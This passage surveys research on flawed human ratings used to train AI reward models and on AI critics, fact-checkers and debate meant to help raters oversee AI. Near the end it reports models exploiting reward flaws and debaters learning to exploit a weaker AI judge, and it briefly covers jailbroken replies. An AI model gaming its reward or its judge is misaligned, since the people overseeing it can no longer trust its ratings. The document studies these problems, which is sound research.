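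Later models relax some of this. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) describes an extension that gives each question its own parameter alongside each rater's ability, then goes further by allowing a separate chance of success for every pairing of rater and question. These models can handle the uneven difficulty that limits majority votes. But they must still assume some competence, because a question that most people get wrong looks just like an easy question with the opposite answer. Reference labels for a few items would show which answer is right, and would also expose Dan and Eve.

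### Harsh raters and lenient ones

Many ratings are scores, not choices between categories, and people use scales differently. One rater gives most summaries a 7 while another rarely goes above a 5. Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades, because a student's essay mark shouldn't depend on who happened to read it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a standard model from that field to ratings of AI outputs. For each step up the scale, it assumes that

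ln(chance of the higher score / chance of the lower score) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion (such as coherence), ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is the difficulty of that step for that rater. If an output has θ = 1 and both δ and τ are zero, a lenient rater with ρ = −0.5 gives the higher of two neighboring scores 82% of the time, while a severe rater with ρ = 1 does so 50% of the time. The pattern in a rater's τ values shows whether the rater avoids the ends of the scale.

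The data came from OpenAI's work on summarization. Fifteen trained raters had used a 1-to-7 scale to score summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered summaries from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a program that copied an article's first three sentences. When two people had scored the same summary, they gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the results ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because raters often gave a 7, and chance agreement is high when most scores are the same.

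Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. The T5 model had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other model and above the human-written summaries. Unusually harsh raters had scored the larger of these two, so its raw average was too low.

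Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept, and the new ranking should be read with some caution. They fitted a separate model for each source of summaries because they couldn't estimate a joint one. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so part of the change in ranking may come from how each fit set its scale.

The correction also measures severity only relative to the other raters. Subtracting 1 from every output's quality and every rater's severity leaves the predicted scores unchanged. If all fifteen raters were too generous to fluent summaries that got a fact wrong, their generosity would raise θ for those summaries. The model can establish that Rater 10 was harsher than the rest, but not whether Rater 10 was the only one applying the scale as intended.

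Severity matters less for reward models trained on comparisons. A rater who marks every answer down by one point still makes the same choice between two answers. Comparisons therefore remove this error, which is one reason to prefer them to scores, but they don't correct for a rater who is harsh only on blunt answers.

### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer might instead drop the least reliable raters before combining the others' ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much difference this would make on two data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100.

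Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same material twice, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM 20% of such pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 36%. One person scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers help, as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs with identical content and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference to report.

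To divide the raters, they used a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

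A value near zero means the person gives similar scores to requests on the same theme, and a value near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the person's scores. Filtering with this measure flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering also shifted mean ratings by over 13 points, but in the paper's analysis that figure (13.19) is the difference between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. In a simulation that drew five raters per request, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

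These results clearly show that the choice of raters matters, but it is less clear that filtering removes error. A rater who gives every privacy request 80 and every financial request 20 has zero variance within each theme, and so counts as perfectly consistent. Another rater might read each request closely and, in both themes, give half the requests 80 and half 20. This rater scores about 1 and looks no better than random. The measure therefore favors raters who judge by topic over those who distinguish a question about protecting a password from one about stealing it.

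The less consistent raters were also more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the verdicts. But removing these raters removes a point of view along with the noise, and without reference labels nobody can tell which verdicts were mistakes. Age, politics, education and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that the filter would not exclude one demographic group in particular. Inconsistency scores varied continuously, with no clear split between good and bad raters, so any cutoff is a matter of choice.

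Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can discard valid ratings and leave open whether it produces better reward models. Besides the repeated questions and lower weights mentioned earlier, they suggest letting raters answer "unsure". On a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them would cost another $250. Repetition is a fairer test than variance within a theme because it compares two judgments of the same thing by the same person.

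### Raters under strain

The same person may also judge differently at different times, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions could cause this. They suggest that raters who have spent weeks reading distressing material may come to favor replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and to mark down replies that move quickly to advice. Raters often work for the same contractor on the same schedule, so many of them could shift together. They would then agree with one another, and neither a majority vote nor Dawid and Skene's method would detect the shift.

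Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and say they have no direct evidence that psychological strain has altered preference ratings. The evidence of strain itself comes mainly from content moderators and safety labelers. In their illustrative example, 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes these people 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. An even split then becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting reply, and the fitted gap in reward is 0.12. A model that started out giving both replies equally often would, by the formula for ideal training, give the comforting one 77% of the time at κ = 10.

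They make five predictions. The most direct is that raters favor validating replies more as they see more distressing content. Only the companies hold the records needed to test this. The other four concern the trained models, which outsiders can test. For example, rater strain should make a model more comforting about grief or loneliness but not about ordinary factual questions. If a company just wanted a friendlier product, its model would presumably be warmer everywhere. But the pattern could have other causes, such as a company deliberately designing its model to be gentle with grieving users.

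An audit of the ratings would look for drift during a shift, or for changes that many raters show at once. The hypothesis would lose support if ratings stayed stable after controlling for the topic, the model version and the instructions. This comparison has an advantage over the methods above because it compares each rater with themselves in better conditions. It still assumes that the rested judgment is better. That seems right for most questions, but a distressed rater may have a better sense of what a distressed user wants to hear.

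### When raters want different things

Every method so far treats disagreement between raters as a sign that somebody is wrong, but often nobody is. One rater may prefer blunt answers and another tactful ones. Or, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, two raters may have answered different questions, because one took "helpful" to mean informative and the other took it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions would fix this kind of misunderstanding, but not a difference in preferences.

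A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to merge these differences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions they had or what kind of mistake they tend to make. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count. This measure, which voting theorists have long studied as a way to run elections, is the share of raters who prefer an answer to another, averaged over the other answers.

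Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college and learns from its users' ratings. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is then worth an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user. But 80% of users vote against it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

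Better statistics can't recover the average from anonymous votes because, as with shared bias, different situations can produce the same ratings. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the grant out would be right, but the votes would still split 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't always determine which answer has the higher average value. They also prove that the ranking is correct when hidden differences add the same kind of noise to every answer. Grant information doesn't meet this condition because people differ about it far more than about most replies.

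*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same thing happens in direct preference optimization, a common method that trains the AI on comparisons without a separate reward model.

One is that training can favor an answer nobody much likes. Imagine three equally large groups of readers who value summaries as follows.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
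|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with each alternative. If everyone always picked the summary they valued more, medium summaries would win 67%.

The ranking therefore also depends on which answers the developer happened to include. In one example, raising a third answer's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, even with unlimited ratings. Borda counts also reward strategic voting. A rater who wants one answer to win can vote against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is clearly better.

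### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should learn a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simpler of their two versions, each answer has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a rater picks A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, raters pick A 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, they pick it 64% of the time. A model can tell a wide spread from a small difference in means by looking across many comparisons, because an answer with a wide spread sometimes loses to much worse answers and sometimes beats much better ones.

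They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where half of the ratings reflected which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful. The model didn't know which instruction raters had followed. With the simpler version, answers' average scores accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% with the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% with both together. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated that information was missing.

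They then used the learned distributions to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A jailbroken reply often looks both helpful and harmful, so its scores should vary widely. A cautious developer can score each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. The distributional rows below use their second version, which learns a probability for each of several possible scores.

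| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken reply | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score cut the jailbreak rate by about half compared with the standard model, but learning the distribution did not help by itself.

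This caution suits harmful replies, but it would make the Pell Grant case worse. Information about the grant is worth +20 to some users and −1 to most, so a score based on the bottom of the distribution is −1, and the chatbot still leaves the information out. The distribution shows that people's ratings conflict, but a developer has to decide whether the conflict is a warning, a minority's need or a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people examine the answers with the widest spread before deployment. A wide spread can come from irrationality or from differences in values, and their definition of hidden context includes both.

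### Keeping raters' judgments separate

Recording who gave each rating makes it possible to correct toward the average reward. Shirali and colleagues found that even pairing each rating with one other by the same person allows an approximate correction. If every group of raters judges every pair of answers, an exact correction is possible using only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Suppose one group values A over B by 3 and another values B over A by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both groups choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these is 2, which is the sum of the two gaps (3 − 1), so the average gap is 1 in favor of A.

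However, the groups disagree the other 71% of the time, and the method throws those ratings away. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method of this kind can use the discarded ratings and still guarantee the right answer. They conclude that developers who want both accuracy and efficiency need to train a separate reward model for each kind of rater, which takes considerable computing and storage.

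Averaging the groups' rewards also depends on an error model, because we can't tell from ratings alone whether a group rates carelessly or has weak preferences. If low-income students rate in a hurry, their fitted rewards shrink, and the average underweights them again.

Other researchers avoid the average. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024, revised 2025) treats the preferences of conflicting groups as separate objectives. It looks for AI behavior that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could serve one group better without serving another worse. In the college example, both mentioning the grant and leaving it out meet this standard, so someone still has to choose between them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead infers a hidden variable for each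 user, so different users can get different answers. A chatbot that recognized a low-income student could mention the grant only to that student.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking raters about three answers, because pairwise choices can't reveal the mix of preferences when nobody has recorded who gave which rating. Suppose half of all raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If each rater ranks all three, only two of the six possible orders appear, so the two groups are easy to see.

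Modeling each rater separately preserves minority values, but it also preserves raters' mistakes. In the flattery example, such a system would learn to flatter the 60% who chose the flattering answer and to correct the other 40%. If the 60% know the facts and simply enjoy agreement, this may be what they want. If they believed the false claim, the system would keep confirming it to them, even though they need the correction more than the other 40% do.

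## AI critiques and evidence for raters

Raters who believe a false claim will keep approving answers that repeat it, and when most raters believe it, a majority vote won't correct the error. Before raters judge an answer, a developer can point out what they would otherwise miss. Another AI model is the cheapest source of this help. It can criticize the answer, look up evidence, or debate a second model in front of the rater.

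Raters who trust an AI assistant may copy its mistakes. This is called over-reliance when the raters would not have made those mistakes alone. The assistant's help improves ratings only if raters can tell its good advice from bad.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. Contractors wrote critiques of the models' summaries, and the models learned to imitate those critiques. In the paper's example, a summary describes a story set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is the video game Minecraft.

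The researchers then asked raters to list every flaw they could find in three kinds of summary: those the model wrote, those a person wrote honestly, and those the same person wrote with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Some raters worked alone, while others saw eight AI-written critiques that they could adopt with a click.

Raters given critiques found about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters. They found fault with 78% of the AI-written summaries, compared with 54%, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

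Raters could have reached these numbers by clicking on wrong critiques. The deliberately flawed summaries allow a check, because their writers knew what the flaw was. Unassisted raters found it 27% of the time and assisted raters 45% of the time. Assistance didn't make raters more discerning, since the writers judged 73% of the critiques from unassisted raters to be valid and 71% of those from assisted raters. Assisted raters gave more critiques, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

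The critic learned from the same pool of contractors who later used it. It could help a tired or hurried rater catch a flaw that another contractor would have noticed. It offered much less protection against a bias that the whole pool shared, because contractors who like flattery have little reason to criticize it.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could often detect that a summary was flawed but not describe the flaw, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. They first tried helping raters compare two answers, the source of data for most reward models, but found that task harder to work with. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the same work, adds that summaries are not really difficult to evaluate, because each takes a person only about ten minutes.

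### Training a critic on bugs that someone planted

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved to harder material: computer code written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a relative of GPT-4 that they trained with RLHF. Raters' opinions of critiques therefore shaped a tool meant to correct raters' opinions, so the training needed some independent information about which critiques were right. The researchers got it by having contractors plant the bugs:

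1. A contractor edits code from ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug. In one example, a function should create several separate lists, but after the edit it creates one list and refers to it several times, so changing one entry changes them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also check that an existing AI critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
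3. The contractor compares three AI critiques with their own description. They score each for whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it leaves out anything serious, whether it includes trivial complaints or invented problems, and how helpful it is overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and further training adjusts the critic to score highly.

The planted bug works as a reference label, like the labeled sentences used to build Wei and colleagues' synthetic data. Contractors agreed with one another more about critiques when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

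The method needs reference labels, but a developer can create them by planting known errors. This should also work for a biography, where someone could change a date. It is much less clear what it would mean to plant a known error of tone in a letter of condolence.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, even though these contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code where ChatGPT had made the mistake itself. However, a rater had already caught each of ChatGPT's mistakes, so the second result is weak evidence about bugs that people overlook.

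### Catching flaws and inventing them

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also invents more. McAleese and colleagues control this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticized

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising the bonus to 0.3 makes the totals 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one ranks higher.

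The researchers don't know which setting gives the best ratings. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting, which would have cost too much.

Whether critiques help raters depends partly on how common bugs are. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic finds 8 of them but also invents a serious bug in 18 of the 90 sound programs. A rater who believes every critique misjudges 20 programs (the 2 missed bugs and the 18 false alarms), while one who approves everything misjudges only 10. To do better, the rater must reject more than 10 of the 18 false alarms while still accepting the 8 real bugs. Most of the code in McAleese and colleagues' training data contained a planted bug, so false alarms would matter more in ordinary use.

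Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. These joint critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors helped mainly by deleting false claims.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to "flawless" answers 6% of the time.

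The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, for example, then 24% of the flagged ones would be 6% of all the answers, and the critiques would have uncovered no more problems than an ordinary second look. In a fairer comparison, second raters would review the same flagged answers without the critiques. The comparison would also need reference labels, since a persuasive critique can lead a contractor to mark down a good answer.

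Better ratings are meant to produce a better model, but McAleese and colleagues never compared models trained with and without assisted ratings because doing so was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They also noted that this might not hold, because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

An AI critic could reduce the total number of rater mistakes and still cause the reward model to learn a wrong ranking. Suppose that unassisted raters overlook a certain kind of bug 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Most of them still rate the buggy code lower, so the reward model learns the right order. Now suppose they all use a critic that never mentions this kind of bug. If they take the lack of a warning as a sign that the code is sound and overlook the bug 70% of the time, the reward model learns the wrong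 order, and a majority vote among raters gives the same wrong result. Raters may still make fewer mistakes overall because the critic helps them catch every other kind of bug.

### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested ways to help raters judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's replies to real users. The reference label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

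They also trained a version of Gemini to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted output, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

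The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Paid raters with no special training in fact-checking were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

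The improvement is small because the raters' 10.8-point advantage applies to only 15% of the sentences. The improvement may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on.

Dividing the work this way also leaves the AI's confident mistakes in place. By these figures, the AI was wrong about some 236 sentences, and it was confident about roughly 125 of them, so no rater's verdict could correct those. If the AI has a consistent blind spot, its 50 runs will tend to agree, and the sentence won't reach the people who might have noticed the mistake.

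### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tried to improve the raters' work on the uncertain sentences. They compared ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts. Only the group that saw the search results together with the quotations the AI had selected was significantly more accurate than the unassisted group.

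The table shows why. The researchers don't report an exact figure for the bottom row when the AI was wrong, but the other figures imply about 45%.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

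Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict moved toward its conclusion whether or not it was correct. Their accuracy rose about 15 points where the AI was right and fell about 16 where it was wrong. Since the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Raters who saw only quotations had to reach their own conclusions, and a quotation could be useful even when the AI had misinterpreted it.

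A verdict alone did not significantly mislead raters, but a verdict with either the reasoning or a confidence score did. Search results without selected quotations made little difference (68.7%), as did the opposing reports (64.9%). Those reports were twice as long as any other kind of help, and raters may have ignored them.

On easier material, raters who saw the AI's verdict would score higher than those who saw only quotations. If the AI were right about 90% of the sentences and raters reacted to it in the same way, they would score about 82% with the full report and about 78% with only quotations. But the AI alone would score 90%, so there would be no reason to ask the raters. A developer who tested both displays on a typical mix of sentences could easily pick the one that does worse on the sentences where raters are needed.

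The tedium of checking does not fully explain why raters rely too much on the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, raters with the bonus were more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the bonus). But among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, the bonus did not reduce over-reliance, and on-screen warnings that the AI could be mistaken did not prevent it.

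The evidence that quotations help is weaker than it may look. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the one success had a p-value of 0.023. With nine tests, a result like that would not be very surprising even if none of the help worked. However, their explanation is plausible, and the statistical evidence for a difference between quotations and verdicts is much stronger on the sentences that the AI got wrong.

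### How practice removed the benefit

Jain and colleagues repeated the quotations condition with more people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was correct on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, this gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unassisted raters.

But the researchers had opened this run to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters had more practice than the unassisted raters they were compared with. A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Individual raters with no help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the raters' majority votes was right 90.3% of the time when raters had no help and 90.5% when they had quotations.

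The full report, with its verdict and confidence score, now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. One explanation is that practiced raters had learned to find the evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added little, while its verdict could still mislead them.

Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting the help they give raters as the raters improve. If a company tests a display on new raters and then leaves it in place, the display could make its experienced raters worse at rating.

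### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined an influential finding by Bowman and colleagues (2022) that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Participants in the 2022 study reported cross-examining the model, which suggested that ordinary conversation could expose its mistakes.

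Recchia and colleagues analyzed 399 of the question-answering sessions, all on a test of factual knowledge. Participants who answered correctly sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

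This strategy can produce high scores without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to half of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 62.5%. A model gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers what they know and copies the model otherwise, they score 50% + 0.5 × 65% = 82.5%, well above either alone. But they have caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions they could not answer, where oversight matters. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

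The reanalysis doesn't prove that people behaved this way. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so length could be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in questions about long stories, which participants had too little time to read, so they rarely knew the answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who chatted with it were right only 69% of the time. Others also saw the model's arguments for each answer and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

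The second experiment gave people far more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and an invented language called Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

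The people with this guidance got 73% right and the people without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Although the participants each spent about 16 hours on research, neither group did better than GPT-4 alone, whose answers were 75% correct.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they did the research, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. The guidance may also have sent them in unhelpful directions. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

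Some of the rise in confidence may have been reasonable. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, the odds that it is right are 3 to 1. Suppose 20 minutes of research reveals a contradiction in 30% of the cases where it is wrong, and never where it is right. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise the odds to 3/0.7, or about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%. This person will become more confident in some wrong answers without reasoning badly, but the effect on training is the same because those answers still get approval.

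In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the help that worked gave raters quotations without a verdict, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants saw the AI's answer before they began looking for evidence. This difference could explain the different results, but so could the difference between checking an everyday fact and checking a point of surgery. Neither experiment separates the two explanations.

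Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested, with two-choice questions and non-experts. They did not try longer debates, and they write that their results provide little evidence about whether AI can help people oversee AI in general. They recommend comparing any proposed method with simply accepting the AI's answer.

### Hearing both sides

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

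Two studies with human judges favor debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

A debate gives judges a reason to doubt each speaker, but the single adviser was persuasive whichever side it took. About 75% of judges who started with the wrong answer ended up right when the adviser argued for the right one, and about half of those who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

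*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 507 people, most of whom judged a single debate about a little-known scientific or technical development. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain could be a return to the average, and it still finished not far above 50%.

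Combining people's verdicts helped, as one would expect if they made different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues let groups vote after the debate and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate together did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

The results with AI judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not a statistically significant change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model of each pair as the judge. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another could agree or disagree with it. This helped the judge in three pairs and made no clear difference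 in the other two.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. One judge checked the answer in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. AI judges, like people, can evidently check less when a critic is present. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

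Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. For AI judges on problems like these, a single critique like those CriticGPT writes may therefore work as well as a full debate.

None of this shows that people who watch a debate do better than people who accept the AI's answer. An adviser with an assigned position is wrong half the time, while the AI in Jain and colleagues' study was wrong only 12% of the time, so trusting an ordinary AI leads to far fewer errors than trusting such an adviser. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which a method had helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that chose its own answer. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before it saw any debate, far more often than people were after one. Accuracy aside, a developer may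 still want human judges because an AI judge could share the faults of the AI it is judging.

The human studies also used models that had not been trained to persuade those particular judges. Such training would reward whatever persuades them, whether or not it is true. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some of the evidence that McAleese and colleagues lacked the resources to collect, because it compares trained models. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in the reward than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. They also mention another experiment in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. AI models gave the ratings in both experiments, so the effect of training on human ratings of critiques or debates is still unknown.

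### What the help assumes about raters

A developer who gives raters critiques or evidence doesn't have to describe how they err, but still relies on an error model in which raters make mistakes because they lack information or attention, and judge well once they have it. In the earlier formula, where the log-odds of choosing A are v(A) − v(B) + b, the help should shrink the bias b without changing the values v(A) and v(B).

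*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind explicit. Its guarantees depend on two error rates that the user must supply: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these rates are 10% and 15%, and an incorrect check always passes the claim. A false claim then survives one check about 24% of the time, and three independent checks about 1% of the time. But if the 15% comes from claims that the person misreads every time, at least 15% of false claims survive any number of checks.

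Jain and colleagues' results partly support the assumption that raters lack information. Quotations helped new raters but stopped helping once practice had taught them to do the task well alone. But the assumption can't explain over-reliance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict had more information than those who saw only the quotations, yet they did worse where the AI was wrong because they gave its verdict too much weight.

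Over-reliance can also turn scattered mistakes into a shared one. Where the AI was wrong, unassisted raters were right 61.5% of the time. If these were votes between two answers, a reward model fitted to them would favor the right answer by ln(0.615/0.385) = 0.47. With the AI's reasoning and verdict on screen, raters were right about 45% of the time, so the model would favor the wrong answer by 0.20. Averaged over many sentences, the AI's help reversed the ranking a reward model would learn, though not necessarily in every case.

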